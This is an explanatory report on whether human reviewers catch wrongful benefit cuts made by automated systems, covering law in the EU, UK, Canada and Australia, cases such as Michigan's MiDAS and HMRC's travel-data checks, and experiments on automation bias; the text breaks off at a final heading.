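The European Commission has proposed changing Article 22. A compromise draft from the member states' governments appeared to drop that change, according to *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) by EDRi, a digital rights network.

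### SCHUFA: when a score is the decision

*OQ v Land Hessen*, usually called the SCHUFA judgment, concerned a woman who failed to get a loan after the German credit agency SCHUFA supplied negative information about her. SCHUFA told the woman her score and outlined its method, but withheld the factors and their weights as trade secrets. It also argued that its customers made the actual decisions about contracts.

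The CJEU held that calculating a score is itself an automated decision if the score plays "a determining role" in what another organization does. The German court that referred the case had found that a bank refuses a consumer's loan "in almost all cases" when the score is too low. If only the bank's refusal counted as the decision, the borrower would have trouble getting an explanation. SCHUFA, which calculated the score, would not have to give one, and the bank generally wouldn't know how the calculation worked.

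If a contractor scores benefit recipients for fraud risk and an agency ends payments to almost everyone with a high score, then under the court's reasoning the contractor has arguably made an automated decision before any official opens the file. It is less clear whether that reasoning applies when the agency runs its own model, because the court relied partly on the involvement of two separate organizations. The regulators' guidelines would still apply to a token review inside the agency.

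A 2023 commentary on the legal blog Verfassungsblog points out that the court relied on the German court's description of how banks use the scores. The same score could therefore count as a decision in one office and only as evidence in another.

Counting how often officials follow a score is easier than judging how well they review it, but the count can be misleading. If a model is right 98 percent of the time, careful officials will almost always agree with it. The CJEU did not have to distinguish lenders who deferred to the score from lenders who checked it and agreed. The US personnel office's guidance tries to make that distinction in hiring.

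### The UK's "meaningful human involvement"

The UK kept the GDPR when it left the EU, but the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced Article 22. Under the UK text of *Regulation (EU) 2016/679 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2016), a decision is solely automated "if there is no meaningful human involvement in the taking of the decision". Anyone applying this test must consider how far the decision depends on *profiling*, the use of personal data to evaluate or predict things such as a person's reliability or finances.

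The statute doesn't define "meaningful". With Parliament's approval, a minister can make regulations specifying whether particular kinds of cases meet the test. These could protect claimants by ruling out reviews based only on a score, but they could also allow a quick check to qualify.

The 2025 act wrote the test into law but reduced the consequences of failing it. In *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world*, lawyer Emma Erskine-Fox describes the change as a move from "ban-with-exceptions" to "allow-with-safeguards". Since February 5, 2026, an organization has usually been able to automate a significant decision if it informs the person, lets them respond and contest the result, and provides human intervention on request. Stricter conditions apply to sensitive data such as health records, which matter for disability benefits. The government can still use such data to automate a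 decision if a law authorizes the decision and it meets a condition of substantial public interest.

*Humans in the lead* (2026), a report for London councils by LOTI and Shoosmiths, explains that human review has two legal roles. It helps determine whether a decision is solely automated, and it is also a duty under data protection law. A council's decision could be solely automated because nobody considered the case beforehand, and the council could still comply with the law by offering the claimant a proper review afterwards.

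The UK's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), published draft guidance in March 2026. According to the ICO's *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026), the reviewer should:

- consider the decision while there is still time to change it;
- be able to influence the outcome;
- have discretion and authority to alter the decision;
- understand the system's logic, limitations and risks;
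- take into account the data and factors behind the decision.

The ICO expects reviewers to apply these criteria to every decision. Spot checks aren't enough, because unchecked cases have no human involvement. Designing the software or typing in the data doesn't count as involvement either. The supervisor who released Ruth's notice in a batch would not meet this standard.

Another part of the guidance could exclude Ruth's case. The ICO says that a system that only applies a simple rule that a person has set may not be making a decision, and gives the example of a business that accepts only certain payment cards. A benefits agency might argue that an income limit works the same way. But the software also had to estimate Ruth's monthly earnings, and that is where it went wrong. The ICO also lists refusing a benefit among decisions with legal effects. It is unclear which argument would win.

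The guidance is still a draft and will inform a later statutory code. The ICO's *ADM impact assessment* (2026) reports evidence that organizations implement meaningful human involvement inconsistently, which suggests they need the guidance.

### Bank checks on British benefit claimants

The UK's Public Authorities (Fraud, Error and Recovery) Act 2025 lets the Department for Work and Pensions (DWP), the country's main benefits agency, order banks to search for accounts that suggest someone may not qualify. Banks might look for savings above a limit or long periods abroad. The DWP won't publish the exact criteria because people could use them to avoid detection, according to its *Government response to the Public Authorities (Fraud, Error and Recovery) Act* (2026).

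The DWP promises in its *EVM factsheet* that "a human will always be involved in any decision taken afterwards" that may affect someone's award or eligibility. The factsheet doesn't specify what that person must check. Big Brother Watch's *Report Stage HoL Briefing on the Public Authorities Fraud Error and Recovery* (2025) urged members of the House of Lords to support a more specific amendment. A flag would not be grounds for suspicion under the amendment, and a person with appropriate seniority and experience would have to review each flagged account.

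The DWP published the final rules for these searches in May in its *Code of Practice on Eligibility Verification Notices* (2026). In its response to a consultation on the draft, the DWP described the searches as a way to gather data for "business-as-usual" reviews of claims. It declined to add safeguards for vulnerable people to the code because its existing ones would continue to apply. If a review leads to a correction, the claimant can ask the DWP to reconsider and then appeal to a tribunal.

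Some respondents feared that the DWP would suspend payments on bank data alone. CPAG, an anti-poverty charity, says the usual processes can include suspending payment as well as changing a decision on entitlement. The DWP could argue that a temporary suspension isn't a decision about someone's award, so the factsheet's promise doesn't cover it. But a suspension, like a cut to the award, could leave a claimant unable to pay the rent.

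UK benefits law does not require a human decision. Section 2 of the Social Security Act 1998 allows "a computer for whose operation [an] officer is responsible" to make many benefit decisions. The promise of human involvement therefore appears to be mostly a policy choice, which a later government could reverse more easily than a statute.

### Canada and the EU's AI Act

Canada's federal government decides how much human involvement a system needs by estimating how much harm the system could do. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making* requires departments to complete an impact assessment and publish the results before they use an automated system. The assessment assigns the system one of four levels. Systems at the two lower levels may decide without direct human involvement, but a person must make the final decision at the two higher levels.

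The Government of Canada's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* explains that the directive covers systems that only assist an officer, even if the officer makes the final decision. A department therefore can't avoid the directive by adding a reviewer. US federal agencies, by contrast, can cite independent human review as a reason that a tool is not high-impact.

One weakness is that departments fill in their own assessments. In its *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool*, the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat tells departments to choose the lowest-scoring answer when they don't know the right one. On questions about possible harm, this could reward a department for knowing less about its own system.

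The EU's AI Act focuses on the reviewer's tools and training. It classes AI as high-risk if public authorities use it to decide who qualifies for essential benefits, or to grant, reduce, revoke or reclaim them. Article 14 requires developers to design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively. These people must be able to interpret the output, understand the system's limits, stay aware of automation bias, and disregard or reverse a result. Another article requires the agency to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

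Article 14 of the EU AI Act doesn't require a person to approve every termination, and the act is not meant to cover software that only executes rules written by people. Its duties for high-risk benefit systems are not yet in force. The EU moved their start date from August 2, 2026 to December 2, 2027, the National Law Review reports.

### Sixty terminations an hour

In a hypothetical case, an official receives a list of people whose benefits a machine-learning model has flagged for termination. She sees a risk score for each person but no reasons. She has the power to reject any termination, and she approves one a minute.

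| Test | Likely result | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| EU regulators' guidelines | Fails | She considers a score, not all the relevant data |
| AEPD checklist | Fails | She lacks information and probably time |
| SCHUFA judgment | The score may itself be the decision | Terminations almost always follow high scores |
| UK draft guidance | Fails | She can't assess the factors behind the score |
| Canada's directive | Uncertain | She makes the final decision, at least formally |
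| EU AI Act, from December 2027 | Probably fails | She can't interpret the output properly |

Her authority to reject a case satisfies one part of several tests, but it doesn't make up for the missing information. Her speed is harder to judge because neither the EU guidelines nor the UK draft sets a minimum time. One minute might be enough if each file contained a death certificate for someone who lived alone, but it would be far too short to decide whether a recipient had hidden a job.

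The result would also be less certain if she rejected six of the 60 cases. Her involvement would be harder to call fabricated, because she would have some influence on the outcome. But if she rejected only the six lowest scores, she still would not have considered anything beyond the model's output.

If the human review failed the test in an EU country, the terminations would be solely automated decisions, which are unlawful unless an exception, such as a national law, allows them. In the UK, the terminations could still be lawful if the agency provided the required safeguards and met any conditions on sensitive data.

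### Australia lets the computer decide

Australian law could let a computer program decide a social security case without an official. Section 6A of the Social Security (Administration) Act 1999 allows the head of the department to "arrange for use of computer programs to make decisions", and it treats a program's decision as the department head's own. Parliament added the section in 2001, according to the Attorney-General's Department's *Use of automated decision-making by government*.

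The main legal question is therefore whether a statute authorized the computer to decide. The OPC's *Instructor Guidance Note* (2026), from the office that drafts federal legislation, says that a system making an administrative decision needs express statutory authority. An EU country could pass a similar law under Article 22, but the law would have to include a right to human intervention.

Australia's openness about automation has some merit. An agency that can lawfully automate a decision doesn't need to hire people who only appear to make it, and recipients know who is legally responsible. But authority to automate a decision doesn't make the calculation correct or lawful. The OPC notes that automated systems must still meet the ordinary standards of legality, fairness, rationality and transparency.

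In July 2023, a royal commission found that Robodebt, Australia's automated debt recovery scheme, was unlawful. The commission called for legislation to govern automated decisions across government. When Kate Chaney MP's *Automated Decision-Making (ADM) Bill 2026* reached Parliament in September 2026, she said that such a framework still didn't exist.

Other recent bills differ on how much judgment to leave to people. iTnews' *Feds move to regulate automated decision-making* reports that the Senate passed a bill to ensure that aged care assessment tools support professional judgment rather than replace it, though the lower house had not yet passed it. A separate bill on disability insurance would let computers make "evaluative" decisions, which call for judgment about a person's circumstances.

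## Has human review caught wrongful cuts in practice?

Human reviewers have stopped thousands of wrongful penalties and let thousands of others through. Most of the evidence comes from agencies that rechecked their own decisions after complaints, an audit or a change of leadership.

The *override rate* is the share of all a system's recommendations that reviewers reject, while the *catch rate* is the share of its wrong recommendations that they reject. The catch rate matters more to recipients, but agencies seldom know it, because someone has to recheck the recommendations that reviewers approved to find out which were wrong.

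### How Michigan's computer found fraud

From October 2013 to August 2015, Michigan's unemployment agency let a computer program decide that claimants had committed fraud. The program, the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS), looked for differences between what claimants and employers had reported.

Theresa Martin had a part-time job while she collected benefits in 2013, according to Northern Express' *Unemployed and Under Attack* (2016). Her employer paid her every two weeks, so she reported half of each paycheck as her weekly income. Her employer reported what she had actually earned each week, and the figures didn't match. MiDAS classified the mismatch as fraud without any human review. She had received about $2,000 in benefits, but Michigan demanded almost $9,000 because it charged a penalty of four times the supposed fraud.

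The agency also averaged wages over a quarter, as Ruth's state did. Suppose a man earned $6,500 in the first seven weeks of a 13-week quarter, then lost his job and claimed benefits for the other six weeks. Averaging would make it look as if he had earned $500 in each of those six weeks and hidden it.

Claimants had little chance to correct such mistakes. The agency sent the first notice to the online account people had used to manage their benefits, which they had no reason to open once the benefits stopped. Martin's lawyer, Mark Risk, told Northern Express that a letter came by mail more than a year later, after the time to object had run out. He said that when he asked a caseworker testifying under oath why the agency mailed that second letter, she replied that people weren't looking at their online accounts. The agency defended the practice and said it encouraged people to check their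 accounts for six years after their benefits ended.

Martin's case took a year and a half. The charges failed almost as soon as the case reached a judge, but she had to call the agency repeatedly to recover the $5,200 it had already collected. FOX 17 (2016), citing a state audit, reported that the backlog of appeals peaked at more than 26,000 in April 2015. Bridge Michigan reports that the state's auditor general found fraud in only 8 percent of appealed claims.

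Officials could have stopped the program sooner. According to Government Technology, records show they should have known about a problem with its data more than a year before August 2015.

### Michigan's error rates with and without staff

The best-known figure about MiDAS, a 93 percent error rate, comes from the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's first review, which confirmed fraud in 1,462 of 22,427 cases. Associated Press (2017) reported that the computer had decided the reviewed cases alone, and that the state was reviewing 28,000 others that computers and staff had handled together. In the second group, staff had also contacted the claimant, according to the agency's *UIA reviewing remaining cases of potential fraud identified by computer* (2017).

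By May 2017 the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency had reviewed about half of the second group and reversed 47.5 percent of the fraud findings. The final results came out that August in the Michigan Talent Investment Agency's *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017). They covered more cases than the state had first announced and divided them differently:

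- The computer alone had resolved 40,195 cases, and the agency reversed 85 percent of the fraud findings.
- The computer had started another 22,589 cases and then referred them to an investigator, and the agency reversed 44 percent.

Officially, 44 percent of the cases with human involvement, or roughly 9,900, were therefore false findings of fraud. MIRS News Service's *UIA to refund $20.8M after nearly 70% fraud cases overturned* (2017) puts the total for both groups at 43,928.

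Some claimants still owed money after their fraud findings were reversed. The agency said that in most of the reversed cases, people had received benefits they weren't entitled to but had not intended to commit fraud. It also reversed findings based on averaged wages unless the employer supplied a weekly breakdown, which employers often didn't. Some of those claimants may have lied, but it is fair to count the findings as wrongful because the agency had imposed heavy penalties for dishonesty it could not prove.

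The reasons for the reversals help explain why staff missed so many errors. According to the May figures, averaged wages accounted for 72 percent of reversals in the staff-involved group. An investigator who accepted averaging as proof would have repeated the computer's mistake however carefully she read the file. Michigan's warrant checks failed Walter Barry in a similar way, because the employee who reviewed his case consulted the same database that had produced the error. In another 15 percent of the reversals, the agency reached the claimant and learned something new. A phone call before the decision might have prevented those reversals.

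### Why Michigan isn't an experiment

The error rate was 85 percent without investigators and 44 percent with them, but the agency did not assign cases at random, so the difference does not show how much investigators reduced errors. The comparison would overstate their effect if the agency referred the cases with the strongest evidence, since fewer of those would have been wrong anyway, and may understate it if the agency referred the hardest ones. The final review also left out 4,955 cases that claimants had already taken through an appeal, and the agency was judging its own past work.

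The agency reviewed only cases that had ended in a penalty, so the figures leave out claimants whom an investigator had cleared.

Suppose investigators received 1,000 flags, of which 850 were wrong, the same proportion as in the computer-only group. If they cleared 732 of the wrongly accused claimants and penalized the other 118, along with the 150 who had committed fraud, 44 percent of their fraud findings would be wrong, but they would have caught 86 percent of the wrong flags. If instead only 44 percent of the flags they received were wrong, they could have produced the same error rate by approving every flag.

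The Michigan figures fit either story. What they do establish is that thousands of false accusations survived some form of human involvement.

Since August 2015, trained staff have decided every fraud case, and state law now requires this. Risk said in 2016 that he was getting no new fraud cases, which suggests the change helped. David Blanchard, a lawyer who was suing the agency, thought the reviewers still presumed guilt. In the year ending September 2016, judges reversed or changed the agency's decision in 41 percent of all cases they heard. That figure includes disputes unrelated to fraud, and some of the decisions may have predated the change. People who appeal also tend to have stronger cases and often bring new facts to the hearing.

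### Australia: officers answered one question out of two

In Michigan, staff relied on bad evidence. In Australia, officers considered each case but skipped a judgment that the law required.

Australia's Targeted Compliance Framework requires people on unemployment payments to complete tasks such as attending appointments and applying for jobs. For most people, a contracted employment provider sets the tasks and records a demerit when someone misses one without a valid reason. A person who collects enough demerits can enter a "penalty zone", where they lose one week's payment for the first failure and two weeks' for the second. The third failure ends the payment, and the person must wait four weeks and apply again.

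Before imposing a penalty, an officer at Services Australia, the government's payments agency, decides whether the person had a reasonable excuse. Until April 2022, the law required the penalty if the person had none. Parliament then changed "must" to "may" in the law, so an officer who found no reasonable excuse also had to consider whether a penalty was the right response. It might not be if, for instance, someone had missed a morning appointment but turned up later that day.

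The computer system stayed the same. According to the Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Automation in the Targeted Compliance Framework* (2025), it canceled the payment as soon as an officer recorded a third failure without a reasonable excuse. Officers did not consider the second question themselves, and neither agency's quality checks detected this. The Department of Employment and Workplace Relations (DEWR), which runs the framework, told the Ombudsman that it had not planned any changes because it had meant the new wording to reflect existing practice.

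This produced 985 unlawful cancellations affecting 964 people between April 2022 and July 2024, according to the Commonwealth Ombudsman's second report, *Fairness in the Targeted Compliance Framework* (2025). The report also found that 46 percent of those affected were First Nations people, who made up about 16 percent of the people using the employment service.

A rule that required only "human involvement" would not have helped here, because an officer had examined every case. DEWR decided to compensate only people who would have kept their payments if an officer had applied the new law properly. By December 1, 2025, it had recommended compensation for 651 of the 964, or about two-thirds, which gives a rough estimate of how often proper judgment would have changed the outcome. The estimate is rough because officials were reconstructing old decisions, some made more than three years earlier.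 The Ombudsman also criticized DEWR for expecting people to find old records to dispute a refusal, so the true share could be higher.

According to DEWR's *An update on the Targeted Compliance Framework* (2025), cancellations and reductions were still on hold that December. The department planned to add human decision-makers to the process during 2026, who would consider matters such as domestic violence and the risk of homelessness.

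### Australia: penalties that officers did stop

The same framework provides some of the best evidence that review can work. Services Australia officers investigated 18,170 reported failures by people in the penalty zone between April 2022 and July 2024. After talking to the job seekers, they overturned 27 percent, or about 4,900.

The Commonwealth Ombudsman lists the reasons officers gave for overturning cases from July 2022 onward. In 21 percent of the overturned cases, a medical condition had kept the person from complying. In another 21 percent, the person was confused about the requirement and, for example, went to the wrong place or came on the wrong day. In 7 percent, there had been no failure. An attendance record would show few of these explanations, so a reviewer who only reread the file would probably have missed most of them.

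Officers also found many mistakes at an earlier stage. Before someone enters the penalty zone, Services Australia assesses whether they can do what their job plan requires. It made 3,820 of these assessments for people with providers between July and September 2024, and in 51 percent of them it found that the person could not. Those people returned to the start of the process with no demerits. In about 60 percent of these cases, the main reason was information that the person had just disclosed.

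These results are limited as evidence about automation. Employment providers, not a computer, had reported the failures, so the officers were mostly correcting other people's judgment. The Ombudsman treats the high override rates as a sign that providers were making poor decisions. The figures also don't show how many of the failures that officers upheld were also mistaken.

The review worked less well for people who found it hard to explain themselves. In the examples the Ombudsman examined, the outcome depended most on whether job seekers could argue their own case and were willing to tell a stranger about their private lives. The review also came after payments had stopped. The system suspended them as soon as a provider reported a failure in the penalty zone, so someone with a good excuse could be without money until an officer accepted it.

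### Britain: what happened when staff skipped a check

In the UK, HM Revenue & Customs (HMRC), the tax authority, pays child benefit to about 6.9 million families. Parents who move abroad usually lose it, but some don't tell HMRC they have left. HMRC therefore asked the Home Office, the interior ministry, to check claimants against airline passenger data and return the names of people who seemed to have been away for at least 12 weeks.

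The data recorded planned trips, which people sometimes cancel. The Detail's *‘Disastrous’ anti-fraud scheme that wrongly cut child benefits to resume* mentions a family whose child had a seizure at the departure gate. The data also covered only flights, so a family that flew to France and came home by ferry could seem never to have returned.

HMRC knew it could not rely on the matches alone, so in a 2024 pilot, experienced staff first searched payroll tax records for signs that the claimant was still working in the UK. The National Audit Office's *HMRC’s use of travel data to tackle fraud and error* (2026) reports that staff removed 527 of 4,183 matches, or 13 percent, before any payment stopped. HMRC suspended payments for the other 3,656 and later confirmed that 1,411 of those claimants were eligible.

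The matches wrongly flagged at least 1,938 eligible claimants, and the payroll check caught 527 of these errors, a catch rate of roughly 27 percent. That is a real benefit, but a modest one for a check by experienced staff. One limitation is that payroll records don't cover self-employed people. The true catch rate may be lower, because HMRC ended payments to people who did not reply, and some of them may have been eligible.

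HMRC expanded the scheme in August 2025. It had planned to use experienced compliance staff, but they weren't available in time, so it used temporary workers. It judged the payroll check too complicated for them and moved it to the end of the process, after the suspension. No law had required the check. Staff in charge of the operation made the decision at a workshop, without formally assessing the risks.

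By October, HMRC had suspended payments to 23,794 claimants. It later cleared 59 percent of them after confirming that they were eligible or finding evidence of UK employment. It found 38 percent ineligible, and the remaining cases were still open in April 2026. HMRC told the auditors that it had not used automated decision-making, because staff had suspended the payments manually. If so, staff took part in stopping payments to about 14,000 families who should have kept them.

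When HMRC brought back a simpler version of the payroll check that autumn, it restored 5,327 payments. Most of those families would probably not have lost a payment if staff had run the check first. Others had to prove they lived in the UK, and people who had traveled to most European countries received a 14-page letter with more than 70 questions.

The National Audit Office warns against a simple comparison with the pilot. The Home Office had searched five years of travel instead of one, which increased the chance of odd matches. HMRC had also begun to let people confirm their eligibility by telephone without documents, so it may have cleared some who were not eligible. Dropping the check may therefore not explain all of the increase in the share of eligible claimants.

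The auditors did not want HMRC to abandon the data. Even the troubled expansion found about 9,000 ineligible claims, and HMRC estimates that it saved £60 million. When the scheme restarted in March 2026, HMRC restored the payroll check as the first step and gave claimants a month to respond before it suspended payments. HMRC started with only 50 new cases a week, and a separate team checked how staff had handled each one. This slower process should spare more eligible families from wrongful suspensions, although HMRC will also pay ineligible claimants for longer.

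### Reviewers with little to work with

From 2013, the Dutch tax authority used a model to score childcare benefit applications by risk, and an official manually reviewed those with high scores. Amnesty International found in its 2021 report *Xenophobic Machines* that the official received no information about why a score was high. The model treated not being a Dutch citizen as a risk factor, but an official who saw only the score could not have known whether nationality had raised it.

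The authority wrongly pursued tens of thousands of parents, and the government resigned over the scandal in January 2021. The model was only part of the cause. Officials also demanded that parents repay a whole year's benefits over small errors, which better explanations of the scores would not have prevented. The number of families harmed therefore does not measure how often reviewers made mistakes.

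In Poland, a computer sorted unemployed people into three profiles from 2014 until 2019. The profile determined what help a job centre could offer someone, such as training, but not whether they received unemployment benefit. Staff could change the profile but did so in fewer than one case in 100, according to research by the Panoptykon Foundation, a Polish digital rights group.

### What a low override rate can prove

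The Polish figure may well be evidence of rubber-stamping, but the staff, like the German lenders who followed SCHUFA's scores, may have checked the results and agreed with them. To find out, someone would have to assess a sample of the same people independently and count how many profiles were wrong.

The override rate, the share of recommendations that reviewers reject, can be a misleading measure of how well they catch mistakes. In one hypothetical office, software recommends 1,000 terminations, 10 of which are wrong. Reviewers reject nine of those 10 and approve everything else, so their override rate is only 0.9 percent even though they catch 90 percent of the mistakes. In a second office, 400 of the 1,000 recommendations are wrong, and reviewers reject 100 of those 400 and approve everything else. Their 10 percent override rate makes them look more diligent, but they catch only a quarter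 of the mistakes and wrongly cut off 300 people.

HMRC's pilot resembled the second office. Its staff rejected 13 percent of the matches, which is respectable on its own, but they still missed most of the eligible claimants.

A low override rate is strong evidence of rubber-stamping when the system is known to be unreliable. If Michigan's investigators had rejected only 1 percent of flags as bad as those in the computer-only group, they could hardly have been reviewing them properly. A high override rate is ambiguous too. Australia's 27 percent reflects both attentive officers and careless reports from providers. If the reports improved, the rate would fall even if the officers worked just as hard.

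The table sets the cases side by side. The percentages do not all measure the same thing, so they can't rank the agencies.

| Case | Reviewer's role | Volume | Measured error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Michigan, computer only | None before the fraud finding | 40,195 cases | 85% of fraud findings reversed |
| Michigan, with an investigator | Handled the case after the computer flagged it | 22,589 cases | 44% of fraud findings reversed |
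| Australia, cancellations | Judged the excuse, but not whether to cancel | 985 cancellations | All unlawful; compensation recommended for 651 of 964 people |
| Australia, reported failures | Spoke to the job seeker before any penalty | 18,170 reports | 27% overturned; errors among the rest unknown |
| Australia, capability assessments | Assessed whether the person could meet the job plan | 3,820 assessments | 51% could not |
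| UK, 2024 pilot | Checked payroll records before suspending payment | 4,183 matches | 13% removed; 39% of those suspended were eligible |
| UK, 2025 expansion | Suspended payments without the payroll check | 23,794 suspensions | 59% cleared |
| Netherlands | Reviewed high-risk applications without the reasons for the score | No comparable count | Unknown for reviewed cases |
| Poland | Could change the computed profile | No comparable count | Under 1% changed; accuracy unknown |

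## Why do reviewers defer to the computer?

Staff in the UK tax authority's pilot missed most of the eligible claimants whom the travel data had wrongly flagged. Case records seldom show why. A reviewer who approves a wrongful cut may have trusted the software, lacked a fact that would have changed her mind, or noticed the problem and approved the cut anyway. Experiments can help distinguish these explanations because researchers know which advice is wrong and can vary one condition at a time.

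### Six explanations and what each predicts

Suppose software recommends ending Ruth's food benefits because of the $7,800 from the warehouse, and the cut needs a caseworker's approval. The table gives six reasons the caseworker might approve it. One is *selective adherence*, the tendency to follow advice that fits a stereotype and question advice that doesn't.

| Explanation | What the reviewer does | What would change her decision |
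|---|---|---|
| Automation bias | Accepts the closure although the file shows that the job ended | The same advice from a colleague |
| Selective adherence | Accepts the closure because it fits her idea of people like Ruth | The same file with a different person's name |
| Missing information | Approves because nothing on her screen shows when the job ended | Seeing the date |
| Time pressure | Approves without opening the file | A smaller caseload |
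| Loss of skill | Reads the file but doesn't see that the calculation is wrong | Practice at deciding cases without the software |
| Unequal personal cost | Doubts the closure but approves it | Facing as much blame for a wrongful cut as for an overpayment |

Several of these causes can affect the same reviewer, but they still need to be distinguished because a warning about automation bias won't help a caseworker who can't see the date.

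### Do people trust a computer more than a colleague?

Much of the early research on automation bias concerned pilots. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) explains that pilots in highly automated cockpits tended to rely on automated cues instead of looking for information themselves. Researchers distinguish errors of *omission*, where a person misses a problem that the system did not flag, from errors of *commission*, where a person acts on a wrong recommendation despite evidence against it. A reviewer who approves a wrongful cut makes an error of commission.

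Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc tested whether people defer to computers in public-sector decisions. In experiments in the Netherlands, they gave participants a prediction of a teacher's performance that conflicted with other evidence about the teacher. They told some participants that the prediction came from an algorithm and others that it came from a human expert. Participants did not follow the algorithm more often than the expert, as they should have if they had a special trust in computers. This was true in a study of 605 people, a second of 904, and a third of 1,345 civil servants.

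The participants gave the algorithm's advice about as much weight as an expert's. Ruth's caseworker might approve the closure just as readily if a colleague had recommended it.

A more recent trial, *LLMs in social services* (Gosciak, Giannella and colleagues, 2026), found that wrong advice made caseworkers much less accurate. The researchers recruited 125 caseworkers from nonprofit organizations in Los Angeles and asked each 45 difficult multiple-choice questions about California's SNAP rules. A control group of 31 answered alone, while the other 94 saw a chatbot's suggestion beside every question. The researchers had prepared both right and wrong suggestions, so they could make one person's chatbot 53 percent accurate and another's perfect.

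Caseworkers without a chatbot answered 49 percent of the questions correctly, and those with one averaged 70 percent. On the 35 questions where at least some participants received a wrong suggestion, caseworkers answered 38 percent correctly on their own, 73 percent with a correct suggestion and about 19 percent with a wrong one. On the easiest questions, a wrong suggestion reduced accuracy from 75 percent to 30 percent. Many of the caseworkers who answered these incorrectly after a wrong suggestion would presumably have been right without it, but the size of the drop is uncertain because only four questions counted as easy.

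These percentages only approximate how often caseworkers caught the chatbot's errors, because a caseworker could reject its wrong answer and then choose another wrong one. The trial also had no group that received advice from a person, so it can't show whether caseworkers deferred to a computer or to advice in general.

The trial does show that caseworkers judged the advice badly. Their estimates of their chatbot's accuracy had almost no correlation with its actual accuracy (0.04). They reported following its advice about 70 percent of the time, and agreement did not differ significantly between good chatbots and bad ones. They also rejected plenty of good advice. Even with a chatbot that was always right, they answered only 65 percent of the hard questions correctly.

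Professionals in a European Commission experiment seemed to err in the opposite direction. *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making* (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, 2024), a paper from the Commission's Joint Research Centre, describes the experiment, which tested 1,411 people who worked in human resources or banking in Italy and Germany. Each participant chose 12 times between two applicants for a job or a loan. The applicants were real people who had earlier done timed arithmetic or decided how much of a loan to repay, and participants earned more if they picked someone who had done well.

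Even when the AI clearly graded one applicant above the other, participants chose that applicant only about 55 percent of the time, barely more often than by chance. Most of them would have earned significantly more by always following the AI. The researchers describe this as *algorithm aversion*, a reluctance to rely on a computer's advice even when it is good.

The type of task may explain part of the difference. De-Arteaga and colleagues note that research on automation bias has mostly used problems with an answer a person could in principle establish, such as finding a fault in a machine. Research on algorithm aversion has mostly used forecasts of people's behavior. The experiments here fit that pattern fairly well, since a question about SNAP rules has a right answer, while predicting a teacher's performance or a borrower's honesty is a forecast. But the experiments differ in other ways,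 such as whether the advice came as a grade or a written answer. If the pattern holds, a caseworker will be quicker to accept a wage match than a score that predicts fraud.

### When the advice fits a stereotype

In their second study, Alon-Barkat and Busuioc also varied the teacher's ethnic background. Participants were more likely to follow a prediction of poor performance when the teacher belonged to a negatively stereotyped minority. It made no significant difference whether the prediction came from an algorithm or a person.

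The civil servants in the third study did not show this pattern. The researchers ran that study shortly after the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, and they suggest the scandal had made officials more alert to discrimination. That is plausible, but the experiment could not test it. Civil servants may also differ from the general public in other ways, or the effect may be weaker than the second study implied.

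The Joint Research Centre built two versions of an AI to study this question. A "fair" version ignored gender and nationality, while a "generic" version used both and favored men strongly and Germans somewhat. The researchers told participants which version they had and warned those with the generic one that relying on it might lead them to discriminate. Participants followed the two versions equally often.

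On their own, participants had favored women. This preference disappeared with the fair AI and became a preference for men with the generic AI. The generic AI also led them to discriminate against Italians. So the advice changed which applicants people chose, even though they had been explicitly warned and appeared mostly to disregard it.

Gaudeul and colleagues conclude that people showed selective adherence, following the generic AI more often when it shared their preferences. Their analysis makes this less certain, because participants' stated preferences influenced their choices about as much without AI as with it. People may have simply kept applying the preferences they already had. EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025), a summary of the same study, concludes that human oversight alone is not enough to prevent discrimination. The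 experiment supports that conclusion whether or not people followed the AI selectively.

Evidence from courts supports the same conclusion. De-Arteaga and colleagues cite a 2019 working paper by Alex Albright on bail decisions in Kentucky, where judges received a risk rating for each defendant. Judges overrode low and moderate ratings more often for Black defendants than for white ones. If caseworkers behaved similarly, an office's reviewers could catch a respectable share of wrongful cuts overall but catch them much more often for one group of recipients than for another.

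### How child-welfare screeners spotted faulty scores

The most encouraging evidence comes from real decisions. In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, call screeners at a child abuse and neglect hotline decide which reports the county should investigate. In August 2016 the county began showing them a risk score from 1 to 20, which a model calculated from government records. If the model predicted a high enough risk that a child would be removed from home, a screener needed a supervisor's approval not to investigate.

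Then a technical fault fed wrong values into the model. Most of the resulting errors were small, but some were large enough to change whether a case needed a supervisor's approval. De-Arteaga and colleagues later compared the score screeners saw in each case with the score the model should have produced.

The screeners used some judgment of their own when the displayed scores were wrong. Among cases with a displayed score between 11 and 15, they sent almost 60 percent for investigation when the true score was higher, and around 30 percent otherwise. Social workers then visited the investigated families and opened a case for more than half of those whose displayed scores were too low, compared with 15 percent of the others in that range. The screeners had apparently recognized real problems that the displayed scores understated.

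Screeners were worse at noticing scores that were too high, with a clear difference only at the top of the scale. They investigated 66 percent of all cases marked as needing approval to drop, and 57 percent of those marked by mistake. They went along with the mistaken mark more often than not, though some of those families may have warranted a visit for other reasons.

A wrongful benefit cut resembles a score that is too high, because in both cases the system singles out someone it should have left alone. Reviewers sometimes catch this kind of error. De-Arteaga and colleagues describe a study of Maryland judges who tended to discount sentencing recommendations that a clerical mistake had made too harsh, and to accept mistakenly lenient ones for violent offenses.

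The screeners probably didn't know about the fault, but they had heard the caller describe the situation and could open the county's records, which still held the correct history when the model was using wrong values. They also had time to look, and had learned to make these decisions before the score existed. De-Arteaga and colleagues think these conditions helped, but they were studying past decisions, so they couldn't test a condition by changing it.

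Few benefit reviewers have all of these advantages. The Australian officers who spoke to job seekers had something like the phone call, and the British staff who searched payroll records had an independent source. The Dutch official who received a high score without reasons had much less information. Ruth's caseworker is somewhere in between, because she can open the application but won't learn what the records leave out unless she contacts Ruth.

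### Time, skill and the price of disagreeing

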